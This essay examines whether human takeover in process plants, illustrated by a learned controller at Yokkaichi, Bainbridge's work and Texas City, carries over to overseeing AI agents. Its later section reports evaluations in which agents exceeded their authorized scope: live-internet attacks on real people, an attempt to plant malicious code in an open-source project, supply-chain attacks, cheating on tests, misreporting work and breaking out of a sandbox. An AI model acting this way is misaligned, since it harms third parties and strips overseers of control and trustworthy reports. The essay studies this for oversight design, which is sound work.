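# Where the comparison between process plants and general-purpose AI oversight breaks down

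## Taking over a process plant, and what is inferred for AI

A process plant is an installation that continuously transforms material or energy, such as a refinery, a chemical works or a power station. For most of the day an automatic system, the controller, runs it: the controller reads the plant's sensors and sets its valves, pumps and heaters. A person in the control room, the operator, watches the plant and can run it by hand. When the operator assumes control from the automatic system while the work is under way, that is a takeover. (In this sense the word has nothing to do with an AI seizing power.)

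Industry has divided labour this way for decades, and people who write about the oversight of artificial intelligence now cite its experience. They are mostly concerned with general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks, including some the makers did not plan for. Many of them write about agents in particular, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. An agent's overseer, the person responsible for watching it and stepping in, seems to be in the plant operator's position, because the machine does most of the work, usually well, and the human handles the rest.

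How useful that resemblance is depends on what makes takeover possible in a plant. A distillation tower in Japan is a good example because its controller was produced by machine learning.

### The tower at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, produces butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant by distilling it from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Two standard methods already ran most of the process automatically. PID control moves a valve according to the gap between a reading and its target. Advanced process control sets those targets using a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond. Neither method could handle one purification tower. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how operators adjusted two valves there about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while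 capturing as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that worked on the problem, rain and snow made the job harder because they could change the air temperature suddenly.

In August 2020 Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, set out to give control of the two valves to a learned controller, whose rule for acting comes from machine learning rather than from engineers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its rule to score better. The program tried actions only on a simulator of the tower. Yokogawa says the engineers built the simulator from the tower's design information, while Control Global reports that they used actual plant data. The engineers then compared the controller's choices with live readings and past operating records, including records of times when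 something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When the engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

For the next six months the learned controller only recommended settings. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computers. The Japanese Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the project at this stage, when the program calculated and a person judged from experience whether the result was fit to use. The companies connected the controller to the valves only afterwards.

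Even then, the engineers used rule-based limits to keep the controller's settings within a permitted range. The plant also kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Interlocks are separate devices that force a safe action when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the controller does. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents help to run a chemical process, follows the usual order of these protections. Each alarm threshold is set short of a protective limit, so an alarm comes first. If the process keeps deteriorating, an interlock acts, and if that does not correct the problem, the plant stops. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process or release an interlock. All the thresholds are based on an operating envelope, the range of temperatures, pressures, levels and flows within which engineers know the plant is safe.

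The companies also kept a fallback, meaning whatever does the work, or makes it safe, once people no longer trust the automatic system. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews with the plant's staff, one staff member says they can switch the AI off if there is trouble and return to "normal DCS operation." For these two valves, normal operation had meant manual control, because neither PID nor advanced process control could run them. Switching the AI off would put an operator back at the screen, adjusting the valves every 15 minutes.

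The learned controller's first long run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside specification. On the old schedule, an operator would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which the outside temperature varied by roughly 40°C with the seasons. ENEOS Materials, which had meanwhile taken over the rubber business from JSR, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this compares only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a saving for the whole plant. By 2026, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, the controller had been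 in routine use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

All these figures come from the companies, through press releases, a customer story on Yokogawa's site, and coverage of a Yokogawa conference that the company sponsored. There is no particular reason to disbelieve them, but a supplier would not have publicised a failure.

A bigger limitation for this question is that the run included no manual takeover, so it did not test one. The run shows that the learned controller could hold the level for 840 hours, but it gives no evidence of how well an operator would have taken over the valves in hour 600 with the level already drifting.

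The nearest thing to evidence is an anecdote. In Yokogawa's interviews, one of the staff recalls that operators rang his mobile phone several times during the 35 days to ask permission to stop the AI, which they already had the means to do. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. Evidently nobody stopped it. But the operators were considering a takeover because the behaviour was strange, at a time when, by the companies' account, nothing was wrong, and they could not tell from the control room whether the strange behaviour meant a fault.

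### What Bainbridge argued

Four decades earlier, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had described the operators' predicament in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that once a controller has taken over the routine work, operators have two jobs left: to monitor the automatic system, and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. She argued that automation undermines their ability to do either. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but draws on studies of operators, pilots and people watching for rare signals.

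An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a beginner when he takes over. If he sets the process swinging, he cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own mistake. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong by the time he takes over.

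General knowledge of the plant has the same weakness, since people recall best what they use often. Knowledge of the plant's present state also takes time to build. Operators who ran a process by hand kept a running picture of it in their heads, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that would be useful later. Bainbridge noted that these operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from a controller at once has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

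She thought monitoring was worse, though it looks easier. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault can no longer be controlled.

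Her sharpest point is that if a company installs a controller because human judgement is not good enough for certain decisions, human judgement is a poor standard for checking those decisions. Yet the company still asks the operator to check that the controller is doing the job properly. The computer weighs more factors, faster and more exactly, than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. The phone calls at Yokkaichi come close to illustrating this. The controller was worth having partly because it made moves that no operator would have thought of, and those moves made operators want to stop it.

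"Ironies of Automation" supports human takeover in some cases and not in others, though readers who know the paper by its title tend to remember it as a verdict that takeover does not work. Bainbridge opens her section on remedies by saying that the right recommendation depends on the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how quickly and how often the process or its controller fails, how much the product and the environment vary, how simple and cheap it is to shut down, and the qualities of the operator. If shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommends that the plant shut itself down. A manual shutdown is enough if the process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. With somewhat faster failures, drilled responses can gain time, provided the operator practises them often on a realistic simulator. Where a failure runs its course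 within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, only a reliable automatic response will work. If such a response is impossible to build and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the plant should not be built.

The paper lists difficulties derived from how human attention and memory work, and circumstances that determine whether anyone can remedy them. Yokkaichi is a favourable case by the second list because it has one tower, slow adjustments, and operators who until recently did the work themselves.

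### The argument carried over to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026), a position paper from researchers at Hugging Face and Data & Society, applies these difficulties to AI agents and makes Bainbridge central to its case. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer."

The reasoning is that developers build agents to be flexible and to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Testing before release therefore cannot cover everything, and someone has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. But that person is usually also the agent's user, with their own task to finish. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them and repeatedly asks for approval, and users stop paying close attention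 to what they approve. They also practise the underlying work less and become less able to spot errors in it.

This is recognisably Bainbridge's conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues reach it partly by a different route. Bainbridge's operator loses attention because almost nothing happens on the display, while the overseer of an agent, in their description, loses it because too much happens. They also add a feedback loop that has no counterpart in her account. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, careless approvals teach the system to produce whatever people approve carelessly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

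The evidence for extending the process-plant findings to AI is uneven. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is about chatbots or automation in general, or consists of developers' own reports that supervising a coding agent has become stultifying. The finding closest to a failed takeover is that developers grow distant from the code they must review and then have trouble finding and fixing even simple faults. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but it does not measure how well people perform when they take over from an agent halfway through a task.

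The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The Yokkaichi case complicates both positions. Operators there did adapt. They were nervous at first but are now comfortable, and one staff member rates the controller's reliability at 100%. They may have learned what normal behaviour looks like. But Bainbridge also predicted that operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time, and their comfort would look the same from outside in either case.

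*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who work repeatedly with AI agents, also opens its review of earlier research with Bainbridge. It treats generative AI as extending the shift she described, with people moving from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They draw on supervisory control, the engineering theory of how people oversee automated machinery, but point out that it was built for "cyberphysical systems with clear ground truth", meaning physical installations where people can establish whether things are going well. They think the theory translates only imperfectly to AI agents.

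Neither paper makes much use of Bainbridge's second list, the circumstances on which remedies depend. Mitchell and colleagues do offer remedies, and some are close to hers. Bainbridge suggested that operators might control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. Both proposals assume that a person can do the task.

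### Two inferences

Plants enter the discussion of AI by way of two inferences, which writers do not always keep apart.

Taking over a plant is hard, even for trained people who watch a single process with alarms and interlocks to help them. The argument of Mitchell and colleagues relies on inferring from this that taking over from an AI system must be at least as hard.

The other inference is that, because process plants manage takeover successfully, AI oversight can work the same way, with an appointed overseer, a stop button, written procedures and trained people. Hardly anyone states this so baldly, but it lies behind a good deal of policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes the work that draws on nuclear power safety for domestic AI regulation as "quite optimistic" that regulators can build on proven frameworks, though that work deals more with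 risk management, liability and incident reporting than with takeover. The European Union's AI Act is closer to control-room practice. It requires that an overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state."

In a process plant, "safe state" has a definite meaning. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) classes the plant as a case of sequenced shutdown. An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in ordered steps. They can do so because engineers have already worked out which states are safe and how to reach them. Perez observes that the legal instruments that mention interrupting AI rarely settle what counts as a safe state or who may order the halt. The Act takes the idea of ending in a safe state from plant procedure, but without the engineering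 that defines such a state.

The two inferences also need different evidence. The inference from difficulty requires only that people struggle with takeover in plants, and some reason to think that AI does not make it easier. For the inference from success, we need to know why takeover succeeds in plants and whether the same causes are present in the AI system at hand. A showcase like Yokkaichi alone cannot show this, because nobody there had to take over during the run that made it famous.

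### Six conditions, put as checks

Six conditions favor human takeover in process plants. The same conditions can be checked for any automatic system for which someone proposes a human fallback. Most of them hold at Yokkaichi.

1. Are the possible states bounded, so that people can write down in advance which of them are safe? The tower has a target level, and the staff describe a model that holds the level within 5% of it either way. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes records that the developers limited the controller's output to a range matching the equipment's safety specifications.

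2. Is the purpose fixed, and can people tell whether the system is meeting it? The project had two written requirements: to match what operators did by hand, and to use less energy than they did while keeping up quality. Laboratories and steam meters can settle both, and neither requirement changes from one day to the next.

3. Can someone predict how the system will respond to an action? Distillation follows known physics, well enough for a simulator to serve as the training ground. It is the tower that physics predicts here, and not the learned controller, whose moves surprised people. But an operator who takes over has to handle the tower, and the tower responds to a valve in the same way whoever turns it.

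4. Does the process usually change slowly enough for a person to act? Operators used to intervene about every 15 minutes. That is the rhythm of routine work, and should not be confused with the process safety time, the time from a failure to the harmful event if nobody and nothing intervenes. It does suggest a process that a person can keep up with.

5. Is there a manual baseline, a proven way for people to do the same work without the automation? There was, and an unusually fresh one. Operators had run the two valves by hand until the project, and for six months of it they entered the learned controller's settings themselves. After four years of automatic running it is less fresh, and ENEOS Materials itself names the retirement of experienced staff as a severe problem for its industry.

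6. Is the system indifferent to takeover, meaning that the prospect of being interrupted or replaced has no effect on its choices? The Liaison Council gives examples of the controller's inputs: the feed to the column, its temperature, the amount of material produced. Readings of that kind carry no information about an operator's intention to switch the controller off, so its choices cannot depend on one. The companies had no need to engineer indifference. It came free with a narrow task.

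The answers are good partly because the engineers chose the tower. Sakura told his audience that they had looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions and had a clear control task and useful data. Those criteria are close to the first, second and fifth checks. Success with a process selected this way gives little evidence about systems that nobody selected this way.

The sources also differ slightly on whether the control model was revised after the plant changed, which bears on prediction. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites as a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the maintenance shutdown. According to an account published with later staff interviews, a new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have coped and the engineers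 improved it anyway, but it remains unclear how much of the year's success came from a model that had not been revised for the changed plant.

Five of the six checks overlap, more or less closely, with Bainbridge's list of circumstances. The sixth is not on her list because she was writing about computers that followed rules, and the question did not arise for them. Perez takes the sixth to be what separates agents from every earlier machine that the law has had to stop: a chemical reaction resists only through thermodynamics, while a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Bainbridge's list also includes the cost of shutting down, which the six checks leave out because it varies between plants. Some can simply stop, and others have to be stabilised first.

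If an AI system fails one of the checks, the argument for copying process plants is much weaker. That argument rests on the plants' success, and if they succeed because of something the AI system lacks, their record is no longer a reason to expect the same approach to work for AI. The overseer may still cope, but that would have to be shown independently.

The differences between AI and process plants hardly weaken the inference from difficulty. Bainbridge described human limits, which apply whatever machine a person oversees. If the machine is also faster than a plant, less predictable, or impossible to replace by hand, the work gets harder, as we would expect from the inference. The differences do weaken it slightly. Where nobody ever did the work by hand, there is no manual skill to fade, so that part of the argument doesn't apply. More generally, the less a system resembles a plant, the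 less we can learn about it from evidence about plants. Ways in which AI is easier to take over than a plant could seriously weaken the inference, and there are some. For example, an overseer can safely pause many agents in the middle of a task.

How much harm a failed check does also depends on the type of fallback. A fallback that continues the work needs nearly everything on the list. One that only makes the system safe, such as an interlock, doesn't need a manual baseline, because nobody has to use any skill when it acts. But someone must still have defined the safe states beforehand, and an interlock works "whatever the controller does" only because the controller cannot reach it.

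## Can the possible states and the purpose be written down?

Engineers usually check for both bounded states and a fixed purpose with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes it as an exploratory method for finding how departures from a system's intended function might contribute to a hazard, a situation that could cause harm.

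### One line of a study

The study team, normally people who design, run and maintain the plant, divides it into sections small enough to discuss one at a time and writes down each section's purpose, called the design intent. Suppose the section is a solvent tank 4 metres deep with a floor area of 10 square metres. One pump feeds in 20 cubic metres an hour and another sends the same amount to a reactor. The design intent is to supply the reactor at that rate while keeping the tank's level near 2 metres.

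Next the team lists the variables that describe the section: flow, level, temperature, pressure and composition. To each variable they apply a standard set of guide words, usually *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *as well as*, *part of* and *other than*. A guide word joined to a variable gives a deviation from the intent, such as "more level" or "reverse flow." Some combinations mean nothing, since nobody can reverse a temperature, and the team skips them. For the others it asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and what protects the plant. Three lines of the worksheet for this tank might look like this:

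| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Outlet valve sticks shut while the feed continues | Solvent overflows and may catch fire | High-level alarm; separate switch that stops the feed pump |
| Less level | Feed pump stops | Outlet pump runs dry | Low-level switch that stops the outlet pump |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the reactor rises above pressure in the line | Reactor contents enter the tank and may react there | Non-return valve |

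In the "more level" line, 20 cubic metres an hour entering a tank of 10 square metres raises the level by 2 metres an hour, so the tank would overflow an hour after the valve sticks. An alarm at 3 metres sounds after 30 minutes, which leaves the operator another 30 to act. If the operator does nothing, a switch at 3.5 metres stops the feed pump 45 minutes after the valve sticks. The team then checks that this switch has its own sensor, because if it shared the controller's, one broken sensor would disable both. McDermid and colleagues write that, as a general rule, engineers design so that no single failure can cause a hazard, and they look especially hard for common causes, such as a flood, that would disable several protections at once.

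Each line ends with a number or a piece of equipment, and the numbers make up the operating envelope. For this tank, the envelope would cover levels between the lowest at which the outlet pump still works and 3.5 metres, with similar limits on temperature and pressure.

No team thinks of every cause, and the envelope is useful partly because it also covers the causes they miss. If a forklift crushed the outlet pipe, the switch would still stop the pump even if nobody had listed that accident on the worksheet, because the level has to rise before the tank can overflow. For the same reason, an operator who takes over can tell that the tank is too full before knowing why.

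All this depends on the list of variables being finite. Five variables and seven guide words make 35 combinations for each section, so the team can finish even though a refinery has a great many sections. It also depends on the intent staying fixed, because "more" means more than intended. This is somewhat harder in batch plants, which make different products in the same vessel. Teams there study each step of each recipe separately, which works because the recipes are written down too.

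### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is a difficult case for the claim that plants are bounded. Workers overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after a month of maintenance, according to the 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigated.

The tower was 170 feet tall. The instrument that reported its liquid level to the control room covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. One alarm was supposed to sound at 7.6 feet and another, wired separately, at 7.9 feet. The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m., and the lower alarm sounded at 3:09, but the other never did. The lead operator kept filling the tower until the instrument read 99%, which should have meant just under 9 feet. The true level was 13.3 feet, already above the instrument's range. By 1:04 p.m. the level was 158 feet, while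 the control system displayed 7.9 feet.

The reading also moved in the wrong direction. According to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005), it fell back towards a normal value from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m. The CSB's calculations relate a flooded instrument's reading to the density of the liquid around it, and that density to the liquid's temperature. As the furnace warmed the liquid, its density fell and the displayed level dropped. The operator's screen also showed the flow of product out of the unit but not the flow of liquid in, so a mismatch between them was easy to overlook.

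The rising liquid opened the relief valves and reached a drum and stack that vented to the open air. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured at least 170 other people.

The tower's safe states could be written down. Liquid level is the first variable anyone would list for it, and "more level" is an obvious deviation. The engineers had set limits and fitted two alarms, but the instrument covered about 3% of the tower's height, the part where they expected the liquid to be. Besides writing down the safe states, people must therefore be able to measure the variables over the whole range that the plant can reach, including the part it is never supposed to enter.

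People were running this startup, too, so they did not have to take over from a controller. That did not save them, because they relied on the same broken instrument a controller would have used.

The bad gauge was only one of several failures. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time to finish. In its preliminary findings, the CSB said that the tower should not have been started because the level indicator, an alarm and a control valve were malfunctioning, and that earlier startups had repeatedly produced high liquid levels. It ultimately concluded that "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation" caused the disaster. An envelope only protects people if the company maintains the instruments and stops when a reading goes outside the limits.

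Still, the investigators could establish which variable had gone wrong, by how much and since when. The remedies for the instruments were equally concrete, namely a gauge that covers the whole tower and tested alarms.

### The same study on an agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a terminal and internet access and asks it to repair a program that fails its tests. A study team listing the variables would have to include the files in the project, the files elsewhere on the machine, the running programs, the installed software, any passwords the agent can read, the messages it sends, the accounts it opens and the money it spends. The team would also have to include every system the agent can reach over the internet, each with its own variables, and everyone who might act on something the agent posts. If the agent writes and runs a new program, the list grows before the team has finished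 it.

The tank is manageable because the many possible causes of harm all act through a few quantities. Whatever causes an overflow, for example, does so by raising the liquid level. Nothing on the agent's list plays a similar role, so it doesn't help the team that a computer technically has a finite number of states.

The guide words don't help much either. *More* and *less* need a scale, and few of these variables have a useful one. *Other than* always applies, but it produces "the agent does something other than what was intended," which describes every possible failure and so doesn't suggest a particular safeguard.

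The purpose is even harder to write down. The same command to delete a folder can be correct if the user wants old build files cleared away, and disastrous if the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. A level of 3.8 metres is always too high for the tank, but no limit on deletion can separate right from wrong unless it depends on what the user wanted, which the user may have explained in a sentence or two.

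McDermid and colleagues regard this dependence on context as normal in safety engineering. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance starts. They also say that even an electric motor is hard to analyse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One car may have a motor for every wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and covering all the possibilities is harder than analysing one real design. A general-purpose model is also a component, with far more possible uses than a motor.

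AI developers have mostly responded by assessing what a model is capable of, such as acting autonomously or carrying out cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues note that these capabilities are not hazards in the engineer's sense. A model could use the same autonomy to produce pictures of cats, search for signs of cancer or do damage, and in the engineer's view, risk can be judged only for a particular application. So even a thorough assessment by a developer doesn't supply the operating envelope that an overseer would need.

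A fair objection is that companies give new employees a terminal and internet access every day without running a HAZOP on them. An employer lists a few rules and relies on the employee to understand that the rest of the world is off limits. If agents shared that understanding and acted on it, a complete list would matter much less. There is now some evidence on whether they do.

### Whether agents stay within their authorized scope

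An agent's authorized scope is the set of systems and actions that the person in charge has permitted. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had gone outside their authorized scope. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

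In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent failures.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity of this kind. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure is not an estimate of the rate for agents in ordinary use.

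According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. It did not specify how they could use the open internet, which AISI had enabled so that they could download tools. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave as people intend (alignment training) needed such an instruction. It relied on the agents to fill this gap in their instructions, much as an employer relies on staff. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

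AISI already had reason to expect some of this. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found in July that every model it tested had at least sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In AISI's sense, a model cheats if it pursues the goal by doing something that its instructions forbid or that lies outside its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8%.

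In September AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, one that targets software other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests ran in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. The 29.2% figure also partly reflects skill, because it counts completed attacks, though AISI found that Astra engaged in unauthorized attack activity more often as well.

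AISI then changed its instructions, limiting the authorized scope to a short list of local systems. This is the obvious way to avoid listing every forbidden thing, since anything not on the short list is forbidden. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Better drafting would therefore not have been enough, since in some runs the model had already identified the boundary correctly.

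Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which is what an overseer would want and which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the request had gone to a person, they would have had a good opportunity to step in.

OpenAI's own tests point the other way. Its system card for Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or obtain excessive access. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security vendor Socket, quotes an OpenAI result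 in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right. Astra may respect a boundary around a single target more reliably than Sol does, and still do worse in a large simulated world with many tempting routes to the goal. If so, the ranking depends on the test, and an overseer whose task resembles neither test learns little from the results. The limit on the solvent tank doesn't have this problem, because whether 3.5 metres is safe doesn't change from day to day.

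In an October follow-up on Mythos 5, AISI investigated whether the agents misbehave only because they mistake real targets for simulated ones. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and edited it repeatedly to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, and the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

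Anthropic replayed the July attack on the open-source project from a particular point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only once the model has reached that point, and the replays don't measure how often it gets there. The difference between models is more encouraging, since it suggests that agents don't inevitably behave this way.

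OpenAI has since treated scope as a reason not to release a model. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. Eastern Eye quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on telling users accurately about its work. The combination is worrying because an agent that exceeds its scope and misreports its work leaves its overseer in much the same position as at Texas City, where the liquid passed the limit while the display showed a normal level.

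### Restricting the tools and data

The best reply is that an agent's overseer could limit the situations it faces by restricting its tools and data, instead of giving it the whole internet. Engineers who build self-driving cars also face an open-ended world, and they deal with it by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive. They then only have to show that the car is safe inside that domain.

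An agent that handles supplier invoices might only be able to read one folder, look up suppliers in one database and put draft payments in a queue. Its possible effects then fit on a page, and a HAZOP starts to make sense. "More payment" is a draft for too large a sum, which a limit in the payment system guards against. "Other than" can be a draft to the wrong supplier, which a check against the database guards against. If these safeguards are in software that the agent cannot change, they work like interlocks, whether or not the agent has understood its scope.

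Limiting an agent to actions specified in advance makes it less general. The invoice agent cannot phone a supplier, search for a missing tax number or write a small program to read an unfamiliar file format unless someone has foreseen the need. The loss is modest for repetitive office work but much larger for research or software repair, where people use an agent partly because they don't know in advance which tools the job will take. AISI opened the internet to its agents for a similar reason. It wanted them to fetch their own tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. A library of approved tools would have met some of the need for downloads, but it would have made those conditions less realistic.

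A domain also needs a rule for what to do when conditions fall outside it. Rain can start while a car is on the road, and a task can turn out to need something the agent isn't allowed to use. The agents that wrongly believed there was no permitted solution should have stopped and reported it. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This should make the situation rarer, but no one can promise that ordinary work can be solved that way.

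The record on whether such bounds hold is mixed so far. In AISI's July incident, the agents ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from AISI's other systems. The sandbox held, and none of the agents tried to break out. The trouble came through the internet connection, which AISI had left open on purpose. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into the simulated networks too. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

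Other barriers failed because people had set them up wrongly. Anthropic describes four incidents in evaluations built by a single partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Much as at Texas City, everyone believed that a limit was in force, but nobody had checked whether it was. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts of other runs and found nothing else as serious.

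AISI made a smaller mistake of the same type in a later test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave both models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended. The models had no internet access this time, so the error exposed only more of the simulation.

Agents have also got past a barrier by their own efforts, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of an internal evaluation. An agent with a difficult goal tries one route after another, which solvent in a tank doesn't do. AISI expects that sandboxes could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. McDermid and colleagues say that traditional safety engineering, with its defined operating environments, is already proving hard to adapt to AI quickly enough.

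The evidence supports restricting tools much more strongly than relying on written instructions. Someone assessing a particular agent can list what each tool can change, find out which limits the agent cannot alter, and test those limits from the inside before the work starts. If the list cannot be completed, the tools are too broad for the kind of fallback used in process plants.

Even a tightly restricted agent can do the wrong thing with the tools it has. An agent confined to one folder can delete the wrong file in it, and the restriction doesn't specify which file the user wanted to keep. A backup that the agent can't access limits the damage, but someone still has to notice that the file is gone.

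## Can anyone predict how the system will respond?

An overseer who notices a missing file and an operator who takes over a tank that is too full both have to act, and both need some idea of what will happen when they do. The operator's problem is easier, because he or she can predict most of the result with a line of arithmetic.

### A tank and its simulator

Liquid doesn't appear from nowhere or vanish, so whatever flows into a tank and doesn't flow out must raise the level. Engineers call this a mass balance. For a tank with straight sides and a liquid of steady density, it reduces to a short formula:

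rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

Suppose a tank is 5 metres deep, has a floor area of 10 square metres and holds 4 metres of liquid. Each minute, 0.5 cubic metres more flows in than flows out, so the level rises by 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 metres, or 5 cm. The tank will overflow in 20 minutes.

The formula also predicts the effects of the operator's actions. Cutting the inflow by 0.3 cubic metres a minute leaves an excess of 0.2, so the level rises by 2 cm a minute and the operator has 50 minutes before the tank overflows. Cutting it by 0.5 keeps the level constant. The operator can predict this without knowing what the controller was computing when it let too much liquid in. Moderate measurement errors also cause only moderate errors in the prediction. If the flow meters leave the excess uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6, the tank will overflow in between 17 and 25 minutes,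 so a careful operator plans for 17.

A balance can also expose a faulty instrument. At Texas City, comparing the flows in and out would have contradicted the falling level on the display.

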